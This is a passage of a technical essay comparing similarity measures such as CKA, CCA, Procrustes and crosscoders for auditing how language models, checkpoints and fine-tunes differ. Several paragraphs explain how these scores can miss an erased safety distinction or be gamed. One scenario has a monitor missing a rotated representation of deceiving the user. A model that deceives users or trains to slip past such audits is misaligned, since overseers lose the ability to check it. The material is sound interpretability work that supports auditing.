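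The table separates what each formula ignores by itself from what preprocessing adds.

| Score | Ignored without centring or normalising | Added by centring | Added by normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine in fixed coordinates | Nothing | Mean shift | Uniform scaling |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Rotation, mean shift | Nothing | Uniform scaling, through ranking |
| Linear CKA | Rotation | Mean shift | Uniform scaling |
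| Procrustes | Rotation | Mean shift | Uniform scaling |
| CCA | Every invertible linear map | Mean shift | Nothing |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling, and other invertible linear maps that leave the kept directions the same | Mean shift | Nothing |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling of the model that supplies the weights, every invertible linear map of the other | Mean shift | Nothing |

CKA includes centring and normalising by definition.

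### Erasing a distinction

Now suppose the successor comes in two versions. Both still multiply the first coordinate by 10, but one shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its original size and the other erases it. A newly trained probe can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly in the first version, but no probe can in the second. The table compares each version with the original X.

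| Score | Rotated by 90° | First × 10 | First × 10, second ÷ 10 | First × 10, second erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.774 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | 1 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.5 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.714 | 0.7072 | 0.7071 |
| Procrustes similarity | 1 | 0.774 | 0.714 | 0.707 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
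| PWCCA, weights from successor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CKA barely changes when the successor loses the distinction, while mean CCA falls by half. SVCCA doesn't detect the loss at all. After the tenfold stretch, the first coordinate accounts for 99.01% of the successor's variance, so SVCCA discards the second. It then averages over only one direction, because it uses the smaller of the two models' counts of kept directions, and that direction matches perfectly. PWCCA detects the loss only if its weights come from the original model, because weights from the successor are zero for a direction it has lost.

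The fall in RSA is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from exact ties. Once the second coordinate is zero, an English and a French prompt are the same distance apart whether or not either is harmful. If the successor kept even a millionth of the second coordinate, the distances would keep the same order and RSA would stay at 0.866.

In practice, the original model would probably have uneven coordinates too. Suppose its first coordinate is also ten times as large as its second, and the successor differs only in having lost the second. CKA between the two models is then 0.99995, Procrustes similarity is 0.995, and mean CCA is still 0.5. CKA can therefore exceed 0.99 even when the successor has completely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.

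*POUR* (2025), a method for removing knowledge from trained models, presents CKA's invariances as an advantage. It argues that CKA stays stable when training or unlearning rescales all activations, and proves that mildly stretching single coordinates changes the score only slightly. The proof is sound, but deleting a low-variance coordinate also changes the score only slightly. If the knowledge to be removed is in such a coordinate, the CKA score will be much the same whether or not the method has removed it.

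### Whether size should count

Advocates of CCA disagree with advocates of CKA about whether a direction with large activations should count for more than one with small activations.

Raghu and colleagues treat each neuron as a list of its responses to the inputs, and a layer as the space of all weighted sums of those lists. Two layers that span the same space contain the same information for any linear readout. Morcos and colleagues add that a network usually applies a linear map to a layer before using it, so the next layer can undo any stretch. Their similarity score, PWCCA, ignores such stretches. They tested it on five image classifiers trained on correct labels and five trained on random labels, which the networks could only memorise. By PWCCA, the later layers were more alike among the networks trained on correct labels than among those trained on random labels. Cosine and Euclidean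 distances did not show this difference.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that the amount of variance along each direction carries information. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of largest variance, so stretching a layer's inputs changes what the network learns next. Networks trained from different random seeds also develop similar large principal components. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores these differences in variance, so it can give the same score to two networks that agree only on their large components as to two that agree only on their small ones.

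Writing both scores in terms of principal components makes the difference exact. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the patterns of the i-th component of X and the j-th component of Y across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ measure how much variance each explains. The mean squared version of CCA is

Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

where p is the number of coordinates in the narrower layer. CKA is

Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

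Each match counts in proportion to the variance on both sides. In the example with the shrunken coordinate, μ is 400 for language and 0.04 for harmfulness, so CKA gives harmfulness one ten-thousandth of the weight of language. Procrustes adds singular values without squaring them, which raises that ratio to one hundredth. Erasing the coordinate therefore moved Procrustes similarity about a hundred times as far as CKA, although the two scores ignore the same transformations.

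The same weighting appears in language models. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) measured the CKA between neighbouring layers of two Llama 2 chat models, then applied CCA to the top few principal components of the same layers. With the top three components, the two measures rose and fell together across layers, with rank correlations of at least 0.86 in nine of ten tests. The remaining test required four components to reach 0.79. With the top ten components, the two measures no longer matched. A safety-relevant feature outside the largest few directions would have had little influence on these CKA values.

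Kornblith and colleagues' best-known evidence for CKA is a matching test. They trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different seeds and used each score to match layers between networks. CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. Their own test on transformers was much closer, although the first result is often cited as settling the dispute. CKA did better at only one of the four positions they tried in the transformers. On activations taken after the residual connection, mean squared CCA identified 95.2% of the layers and linear CKA 73.6%.

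When a successor comes from the same base, an analyst already knows which layers correspond and wants to know what changed between them. CCA's sensitivity to small directions helps with this only if those directions carry something important rather than noise. Morcos and colleagues give some evidence for noise. Many of the directions that CCA found kept changing after their networks' accuracy had levelled off, while the hundred that had stabilised earliest stayed much the same. But accuracy measures average performance, so a direction used only for rare harmful requests could look like noise by this standard.

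CCA and CKA are two ends of a scale. Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularised form of CCA multiplies each direction's contribution by λ/(λ + κ), with one such factor from each model. At κ = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is CCA. As κ grows, the normalised score approaches CKA. They recommend against regularised CCA for exploratory work because the analyst would have to choose κ, but choosing CCA or CKA also fixes κ at one extreme or the other.

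### Too few inputs

CCA cannot distinguish two layers when each has at least as many linearly independent neurons as there are inputs. Weighted sums of either layer's neurons can then reproduce any centred pattern of responses to those inputs, so every canonical correlation is 1. Any other score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps has the same limitation.

CCA can give unrelated layers a high score even when there are more prompts than neurons. If two unrelated layers each have p neurons and their spans are random, their expected mean squared CCA correlation over n prompts is p/(n − 1). With 4,096 neurons and 8,193 prompts, that is 0.5. An analyst who uses CCA on a language model therefore needs many times more prompts than neurons, or must first reduce the number of dimensions, which is why SVCCA discards low-variance directions.

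CKA still distinguishes between models when a layer has more coordinates than there are inputs, which was one of Kornblith and colleagues' main arguments for it. But the ordinary estimate of CKA is inflated then. In a very wide random layer, different inputs have almost perpendicular activations, so each input resembles only itself. The tables of similarities between inputs therefore look like the identity matrix for any two such layers, and CKA gives them a high score even if they are unrelated. If activations spread evenly in all directions, the expected score for n prompts and p coordinates is roughly p/(n + p), which is about 0.80 for 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which reduces the inflation.

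*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that adding noise to a language model's activations raised ordinary CKA, as did shuffling that destroyed the correspondence between inputs. The paper therefore uses a corrected version, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself and adjusts the remaining terms. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead compares each score with the scores that unrelated representations would produce. This removed the advantage wider models got from width alone, and the method also works for scores other than CKA.

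These corrections reduce the bias but do not eliminate it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA or squared Procrustes distance is unbiased. They propose measuring the distance between the two centred similarity tables rather than the angle, which CKA measures. The square of this distance has an unbiased estimator whose error does not grow with the complexity of the inputs. Unlike CKA, however, the distance is not normalised, so uniform scaling changes it.

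### Changing CKA without changing the function

CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, prove what happens when one group of inputs moves far away from the rest in a single direction. Let S be the smaller group, with a share r of the inputs. As the distance grows, the CKA between the old and new activations approaches

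r/(1 − r) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √d,

where the means refer to the original centred activations and d is the effective number of directions they occupy. In the four-prompt example, moving only the first prompt gives 1/3 × 2/2 × √2 = 0.47, whichever direction it moves in. With 10,000 inputs and one outlier, the first factor is about 0.0001, so CKA usually falls almost to zero.

Moving the activations doesn't change the output if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move. Davari and colleagues showed something similar in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations for all images of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, but the same linear classifier labelled both the old and the new activations with over 90% accuracy.

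In a transformer, a large move in the residual stream may not be harmless, even if no layer reads the new direction. It increases the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides, so the other coordinates shrink and the output can change. The theorem still gives the correct CKA.

Training can produce the same effect without anyone choosing which points to move. Davari and colleagues took a classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. They raised CKA between all layers in one version and lowered it in another, and accuracy stayed at 85.4% or above. They also made the grid of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword, and accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. In one altered network they examined, training had moved part of a single class away from the rest of the data, much as in the theorem. CKA with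 a common nonlinear measure of similarity was also easy to manipulate, and vision transformers gave similar results.

Later work found the same weakness in language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models work differently from one another by penalising high CKA between them during training. The models reached low CKA, but their outputs stayed very similar. The paper concludes that measuring a functional difference requires looking at the outputs.

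Davari and colleagues note that these transformations may never arise in many applications of CKA, and they do not reject it. Their warning is strongest when the analyst does not know or control how a model was trained, as with open models from other developers. Someone who wanted a successor to look unchanged could train it with an objective that rewards high CKA with its parent. Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores, including simple ones such as Procrustes. This helps when a score is misleading by accident, but a developer who knows which scores an auditor uses could train the successor to look unchanged on all of them.

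### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can also get a high CKA because they received the same inputs. If two images have similar pixels, almost any early layer will give them similar activations. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a trained classifier, a classifier trained on random labels and an untrained classifier, although their filters looked completely different.

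Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this by subtracting the part of each similarity table that the inputs explain. If K is a model's table and K₀ is the table computed from the raw inputs, the corrected table is

K − αK₀,

with α chosen to make the remainder as small as possible. Deconfounded CKA is the CKA of the two corrected tables, after a step that removes any negative eigenvalues the subtraction has created. It still ignores rotations and uniform scaling. The same subtraction works for RSA.

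Their main example reverses a comparison between two pairs of networks. They made the first pair, two random networks, by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained image classifier, and compared the two networks' first layers using 20 images. The second pair was the original classifier and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

| Pair of networks | CKA | Deconfounded CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
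| Original and fine-tuned network | 0.95 | 0.72 |

By ordinary CKA, the random networks were more alike than the original and its successor.

Cui and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model. They fine-tuned separate copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian versions of the same task. They expected languages less like English to move the model further from its starting point, and measured the difference between languages by how easily a classifier could tell their texts apart. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 for ordinary CKA and 0.92 for the deconfounded version. If their expectation was right, an analyst using ordinary CKA to find the fine-tune that had changed most would have done slightly worse than chance.

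The correction can also uncover small directions. Suppose the table of input similarities in the four-prompt example records only whether two prompts are in the same language. The subtraction removes the first coordinate from both models. Deconfounded CKA is then 1 as long as the successor still has the shrunken second coordinate. If the successor has lost it, nothing is left to compare and the score is undefined, which an analyst would notice. A direction that dominates for some other reason would stay in the tables and continue to hide the second coordinate. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* handles such directions by removing the leading principal components before computing RSA, to test whether a few of them account for the result.

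Deconfounding helps mostly in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks of an image classifier, deconfounded CKA distinguished every pair of trained networks from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than a few. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the inputs' table improved detection in deeper blocks, but it also removes whatever the earlier layers computed. If a successor inherits its early layers almost unchanged, this could remove the feature whose survival the analyst wants to check.

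## Comparing checkpoints of one training run

If a finished model contains a worrying concept, its developer may want to know when in training the concept appeared. Knowing this narrows down which training data could be responsible and which earlier checkpoints lack the concept. A natural approach is to find the concept's direction at the last checkpoint and look for the same direction in earlier ones.

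This approach fails if the concept's direction has changed during training. Suppose two runs each end with a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the first run, the distinction forms by step 2,000, and its direction then turns by 90 degrees. In the second, the distinction forms later and its direction never turns. The table shows the gap between harmful and harmless prompts as a share of its final size, measured with a probe from the last checkpoint and with a new probe trained at each checkpoint.

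| Step | First run, final probe | First run, new probe | Second run, final probe | Second run, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The final probe gives the same readings for both runs, so it dates the concept's appearance too late in the first run. Only the new probe gives different readings for the two runs.

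### Rotation between models and between checkpoints

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained transformers of the same design compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a rotation. McCann extends this account to distant checkpoints of one run. The main evidence comes from nine Pythia-70m language models, each with 70 million parameters and trained from a different random seed. A toy transformer that checks brackets provides a smaller test.

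Researchers often compare two dictionaries by decoder cosine, the cosine between the directions of matched latents. At the intermediate layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart in another model with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. By this measure, the models had learned the same features.

McCann then ran one model's sparse autoencoder on another model's activations and measured the explained variance,

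1 − ‖A − Â‖² / ‖A − mean of A‖²,

where A is the activations and Â is their reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0. McCann also fitted a Procrustes rotation between the models on one batch of text and repeated the test on the rotated activations.

| Comparison | Explained variance without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
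| Toy model, different seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one run | −0.86 | 0.73 |
| Toy model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 of one run | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 |

Scores fall below 0 when the wrong latents switch on or the average activation has shifted. In the comparison of Pythia checkpoints, the autoencoder scored 0.91 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so the rotation recovered most, but not all, of the loss.

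The fitted rotation R also gives an estimate of how far the coordinates turned. For d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R),

where I is the identity matrix and tr(R) adds up the cosines between each axis and its rotated version. These cosines average about 0 for a random rotation, so with 512 coordinates the distance ‖R − I‖ is √1,024 = 32. McCann measured 31.99 between separately trained models and 16.81 between the two checkpoints. The second figure implies an average cosine of 0.72, which corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees. The later checkpoint's coordinates had turned a long way but were still clearly related to the earlier ones.

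Even 44 degrees may be an overestimate. At the input of the toy model, the distance between checkpoints was 10.4, close to the 11.3 of a random rotation, yet the autoencoder worked without any rotation. The fitted rotation was probably arbitrary in directions that the activations hardly use.

In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann calls the Pythia checkpoint result the most dubious part of the experiment because it covers one layer, one run and one pair of checkpoints. McCann also subtracted the average activation before fitting the rotation, so part of the improvement may come from removing a mean shift.

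### Do models differ only by a rotation?

The claim that separately trained models differ by a rotation goes further than McCann's evidence. Explained variance measures only how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, without comparing the two models' activations for the same prompt. In the toy model, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. So a rotation that lined up the directions of largest variance could score well even if the latents no longer represented the same concepts.

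A stricter test is whether each latent responds to the same inputs in both models. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation between a latent's strengths in the two models from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers a real correspondence, but a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only 19% of the variance. Between 15% and 51% of latents exceeded a correlation of 0.5. McCann describes the remaining difference as small, but these figures do not support that description.

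The toy models also differed in how they used their components. McCann aligned pairs of models and removed the same components from each. The effects on the two models correlated at 0.52 to 0.69, below the standard of 0.99 McCann had set in advance.

McCann also reports that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This suggests that the models' coordinates are unrelated, but it is not evidence that a rotation explains the difference, because a rotation fitted between two unrelated sets of activations should also look random.

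The claim has less support in larger models. Sweeney fitted maps between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on held-out text. A rotation explained 15% of the variance in the activations, while a general linear map explained 47%. The two models are different generations of one family, so they probably differ more than two models trained with the same recipe from different seeds. McCann's largest models have 70 million parameters, and the claim remains untested at 10 billion or more.

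The high decoder cosines are puzzling if the coordinates are unrelated. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction would have a cosine of about 0.16, not 0.9. The high cosines could arise if the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their directions changed little during training. McCann does not report the starting weights. If they were the same, high decoder cosines would be weak evidence that the models share concepts.

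Steering vectors also transferred badly. McCann took three from one Pythia-70m model and added them to others without rotation. The vectors changed the other models' output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann describes this as inverted transfer, but the measure used, KL divergence, is never negative, so it cannot show whether an effect has reversed. McCann predicts that rotating the vectors first would help, but did not test this on Pythia.

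### Matching neighbouring checkpoints

A developer who has saved many checkpoints can match each one to the next instead of comparing distant ones. Sweeney tested this on nine fine-tuning runs each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, using three datasets and three random seeds. He relabelled the coordinates with a known signed permutation at the start of each run, then saved a checkpoint every two steps. The task was to match the coordinates of the final models from two different runs.

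Direct matching compares the activations of the two final models. Chaining follows one run back to the shared base model, one checkpoint at a time, and then follows the other run forward. The table gives the percentage of coordinates that each method matched correctly.

| Method | Qwen, 200 steps | Qwen, 1,500 steps | Llama, 200 steps | Llama, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | 61.3 | 60.3 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
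| Chaining | 96.2 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 66.9 |
| Keeping the initial relabelling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Chaining works well when neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. On Qwen, Sweeney matched every coordinate correctly in 99.7% of single steps. Longer jumps were much less reliable. When he matched each final Qwen model directly to the base model and combined the two maps, only 11.4% of coordinates were correct at 1,500 steps.

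Chaining carries a mistake in one match into every later match. In the worst Llama run, the match between steps 308 and 310 misplaced 1,901 of the 2,048 coordinates, and the match between steps 314 and 316 misplaced 2,017. The share of coordinates recovered within that run fell from 82.8% at 200 steps to 0.3% at 1,500, although 728 of the 750 matches in the chain were perfect. Chaining also requires about 1,500 fits for each pair of runs at 1,500 steps, while direct matching requires one.

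Fine-tuning never changed the initial relabelling, so keeping it scored 100%, and all the errors came from the matching. An analyst who trusted direct matching would have reported that about 40% of Qwen's coordinates had changed places during training, when none had.

These results are compatible with McCann's. A single coordinate can stay in place while concepts that span many coordinates rotate, and 1,500 steps of fine-tuning is a much smaller change than 140,000 steps of pretraining. But fitting a rotation made McCann's autoencoder usable again, whereas Sweeney's transfer of an autoencoder from the base Qwen model to its mathematics version worked best with no alignment. To find out whether a rotation helps for a given pair of checkpoints, researchers have to test it on text that wasn't used to fit it.

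### Dictionaries across pretraining

A crosscoder avoids fitting a rotation because each latent can have a different direction at each checkpoint. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. A latent's activation on a given token is the same for all checkpoints. The length of its direction at each checkpoint, called the decoder norm, measures how strongly the latent is present there. A rotation doesn't change this length, so it can't change the estimate of when the latent emerged in training.

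Most latents began to form around step 1,000. Their directions before and after that point were nearly perpendicular, and they turned more slowly afterwards. If a latent was barely present before step 1,000, its earlier direction could be mostly noise, so the sharp turn may not be a real rotation. The slower turning is better evidence that the directions of established concepts change.

The method assumes that a concept responds to the same tokens throughout training. If a latent for one word gradually became one for a whole class of words, the crosscoder might use two latents, and the second would look like a concept that appeared late in training. Ge and colleagues observed a few such splits among very active latents, where the split latents had similar directions but responded slightly differently.

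Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also assume that checkpoints share latent strengths, but they use a latent's effect on a task to determine when it emerged. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from models with about a billion parameters. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb form, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. In a comparison of Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, a latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

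This measure shows when a model starts to use a latent for the task, which may be after the latent forms. It also discards the sign of the effect, so a latent that changes from harming performance to helping it can appear stable.

Bayazit and colleagues chose which checkpoints to compare by looking for jumps in accuracy and changes in the cosine similarity of activations, so fixed coordinates also influenced their choice. In OLMo-1B, activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. Cosine similarity alone cannot show whether such a change comes from new concepts or from a rotation of the directions that represent old ones.

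In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched latents between consecutive checkpoints if their strengths on 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher, without comparing the latents' directions. In Pythia-160M, they identified 51 latents that stayed matched through most of training, 37 of which were already present at step 1,000.

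At step 1,000, these latents already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final ones. Putting the old directions into the final model raised its loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the latents altogether (0.90). A tool that compares directions would therefore date the latents' formation much later than one that compares responses. But Stecher and colleagues chose these latents because their responses were stable, so latents in general may not show the same gap.

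*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) applied the idea to weights instead of activations. It studied the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own row, so the rows correspond exactly across checkpoints. The paper centred and rescaled the rows, which removes mean shifts and uniform scaling, and then fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints.

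| Study | What stays fixed across checkpoints | What may change | What dates a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Its strength on each token of text | Its direction and length | Decoder norm |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Its strength on each token of text | Its direction, length and effect on the task | Share of the effect |
| Stecher and colleagues | Roughly, the tokens it responds to | Its direction | First checkpoint in an unbroken series of matches |
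| He and colleagues | Its strength for each vocabulary entry, when active | Its direction, length and whether it is active | Decoder norm |

The choice of checkpoints can change the history that a shared dictionary produces. In the main dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

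### When behaviour lags behind

A concept can also seem to appear late because the model cannot yet use it in its output. He et al. tested whether Pythia-6.9B distinguished singular from plural subjects. At step 512, a newly trained probe on the last hidden state was almost perfect, but the model chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. Replacing the model's readout with one from another intermediate checkpoint did not help.

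They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A slower readout produced a larger early gap between what a probe could find and what the model could express, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. A training setting that hardly affects the finished model can therefore change when a behaviour appears during training.

Aligning the two readouts first can reverse the result of such a test. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the correct verb form 80.0% of the time with its own readout and 92.5% with the final checkpoint's readout. This suggests that the hidden states contained information that the early readout did not extract. But after He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below the early readout's 80.0%.

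### Dating a concept

For a series of checkpoints, these results support the following procedure:

1. Apply the final probe or autoencoder to every checkpoint in the inherited coordinates. If it works back to a certain step, the concept was present by then and no alignment is necessary.
2. Where it stops working, subtract each checkpoint's average activation and try again. If this restores the score, the problem was a mean shift.
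3. Otherwise, fit a rotation on one set of texts and test it on another. For an autoencoder, check that individual latents respond to the same inputs, and compare the reconstruction score with that of noise with the same mean and covariance.
4. Train a new probe at each checkpoint, including the untrained model at step 0. A probe that already works at step 0 is picking up something in the input rather than a learned concept.
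5. If matching coordinates is necessary, use closely spaced checkpoints and inspect any step at which many coordinates seem to move at once. Matches after such a step are unreliable.
6. Date the behaviour separately, from the model's outputs.
7. If a shared dictionary supplies the date, refit it with a different selection of checkpoints and see whether the date changes.

If the rotated tool and a new probe both detect the concept at step 3,000, but the original tool detects it only at step 100,000, the concept formed early and rotated later. If neither the rotated tool nor the new probe detects it before step 100,000, it more likely formed late. If only the new probe detects it early, the information was available, but the model may not have used it the way it did later. The pretraining studies above mostly measure when grammatical and textual features appear, so they do not show how often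 safety-relevant concepts rotate late.

Suppose a monitor first detects a representation of deceiving the user at step 100,000, and the developer wants to remove it. The distinction matters here. If the representation formed around then, the developer can investigate the data from that stage and restart training from an earlier checkpoint. If it already existed and only rotated then, restarting from the earlier checkpoint would keep it, and the monitor would fail to detect it until it rotated again.

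## Finding new concepts with a dictionary shared by two models

A developer who has fine-tuned a model may want to know which concepts the successor has that its parent lacked. If fine-tuning created a representation of deceiving the user, the fine-tuning data probably caused it. If the parent already had one, it came from earlier training, and the parent's other successors may have it too.

Crosscoders, which can show when concepts form during pretraining, can also help compare a model with its successor. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024 and used it to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with a chat model fine-tuned from it. A crosscoder sorts concepts into those found only in the base model, only in the chat model, or in both. But these lists can be very different for the same two models, depending on the loss used to train the crosscoder.

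### How a crosscoder sorts concepts

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder receives their activations at one layer: h_B from the base model and h_C from the chat model. An encoder combines them into a single strength for each latent:

fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·h_B + vⱼ·h_C + constant).

Training adjusts the vectors uⱼ and vⱼ, so a latent can respond to something in either model or in both. ReLU leaves most latents inactive on any given token.

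Two decoders then rebuild the activations. Latent j has a direction bⱼ in the base model and a direction cⱼ in the chat model:

h_B ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ + constant,

h_C ≈ Σ fⱼcⱼ + constant.

The models share the strength fⱼ, so an active latent contributes to both reconstructions unless one of its directions has length zero. The original training loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty that keeps the description sparse:

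μ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖),

where μ sets the weight of the penalty. This is an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each latent's contribution. An L0 limit would count the active latents instead.

After training, the analyst compares the lengths of each latent's two directions. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm:

Δⱼ = ½ (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)).

It is 0 if the latent has no direction in the chat model, 1 if it has none in the base model, and 0.5 if the directions are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use these categories:

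| Category | Relative norm | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | A chat direction up to a fifth as long as the base direction |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | A difference in length of up to a fifth |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | A base direction up to a fifth as long as the chat direction |

Latents between these ranges belong to no category.

### What the relative norm ignores

As with the pretraining crosscoders, rotating one model's activations does not change the lengths of its directions, so the categories stay the same. A mean shift does not change them either, because the constants absorb it.

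Uniform scaling does affect which latents count as shared. If the chat model's activations double in size, its directions roughly double in length, and a latent that both models use equally moves from 0.5 to about 0.75, outside the shared range. Minder and colleagues saw a smaller shift of this kind because their chat model had larger activations than its base model.

The relative norm also does not measure the angle between a latent's two directions. That angle is informative when comparing a base model with its fine-tune, because their coordinates correspond. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained, 90% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions. In a crosscoder with an L0 limit, 61% did, so more than a third of the "shared" latents had turned by at least 26 degrees. Such a turn could affect a probe that reads the old direction, even though the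 latent still counts as shared.

The angle between a latent's two directions is much less informative when the models were trained separately. Such models have unrelated coordinates, so even a concept that both represent would usually have nearly perpendicular directions. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model (MoE), which uses only some of them. Many latents counted as shared although their two directions were nearly perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share, but the unrelated coordinates could explain it. A better check would compute each latent's strength from one model at a time and see whether the two results agree.

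To address this, they forced some latents to use the same direction in both models. This prevents those directions from rotating between the models and assumes that the two models' coordinates correspond, which nothing guarantees here. They then counted 3,226 latents specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE. Their cut-offs were also looser, at 0.3 and 0.7, so a "dense-only" latent could have an MoE direction 60% as long as its dense one.

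### One concept or two

Suppose the base and chat models each represent harmful requests with a direction of length 1, and on any given prompt the concept activates with the same strength f in both. A crosscoder can describe this with one shared latent, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always activate together. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly.

| Description | L1 penalty, divided by μ | Active latents |
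|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | f(1 + 1) = 2f | 1 |
| One base-only and one chat-only latent | f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1) = 2f | 2 |

Both descriptions give the same loss, so training doesn't favor either. But an analyst would conclude from one that the concept existed before fine-tuning, and from the other that fine-tuning removed one concept and created another. Minder and colleagues call this form of sparse recoding "latent decoupling."

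The tie arises because the penalty adds the two lengths. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two activation vectors joined end to end would penalise √(‖bⱼ‖² + ‖cⱼ‖²) instead. The penalty would then be 1.41f for the shared latent and 2f for the pair, so training would favour the shared latent. However, the purpose of adding the lengths is to push a direction towards zero when the latent is useful in only one model.

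Partial overlap creates the same problem. Suppose the concept is active in both models on requests for weapons, but also on insults in the chat model and on crime reports in the base model. The clearest description has three latents: one for weapons requests in both models, one for insults in the chat model and one for crime reports in the base model. Two latents, one per model, each covering both of that model's cases, give the same loss. The "chat-only" latent then covers weapons requests and insults, but only its activity on insults is new.

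The penalty can also erase a weak direction. Suppose the base model has the concept at 30% of its size in the chat model. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the latent's strength at 1 and let the loss for each model be the squared error plus 0.8 times the length d of its direction. For a concept of size a, the loss is

(a − d)² + 0.8d,

which is smallest at d = a − 0.4, or at zero if a is below 0.4. The chat direction gets a length of 0.6, the base direction a length of 0, and the relative norm is 1. The latent counts as chat-only although the base model has the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

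### Testing the apparent new concepts

To find out how often these errors occur, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They then tested each chat-only latent with a method called Latent Scaling, which multiplies the latent's chat direction by whatever factor best reproduces the base model's activations:

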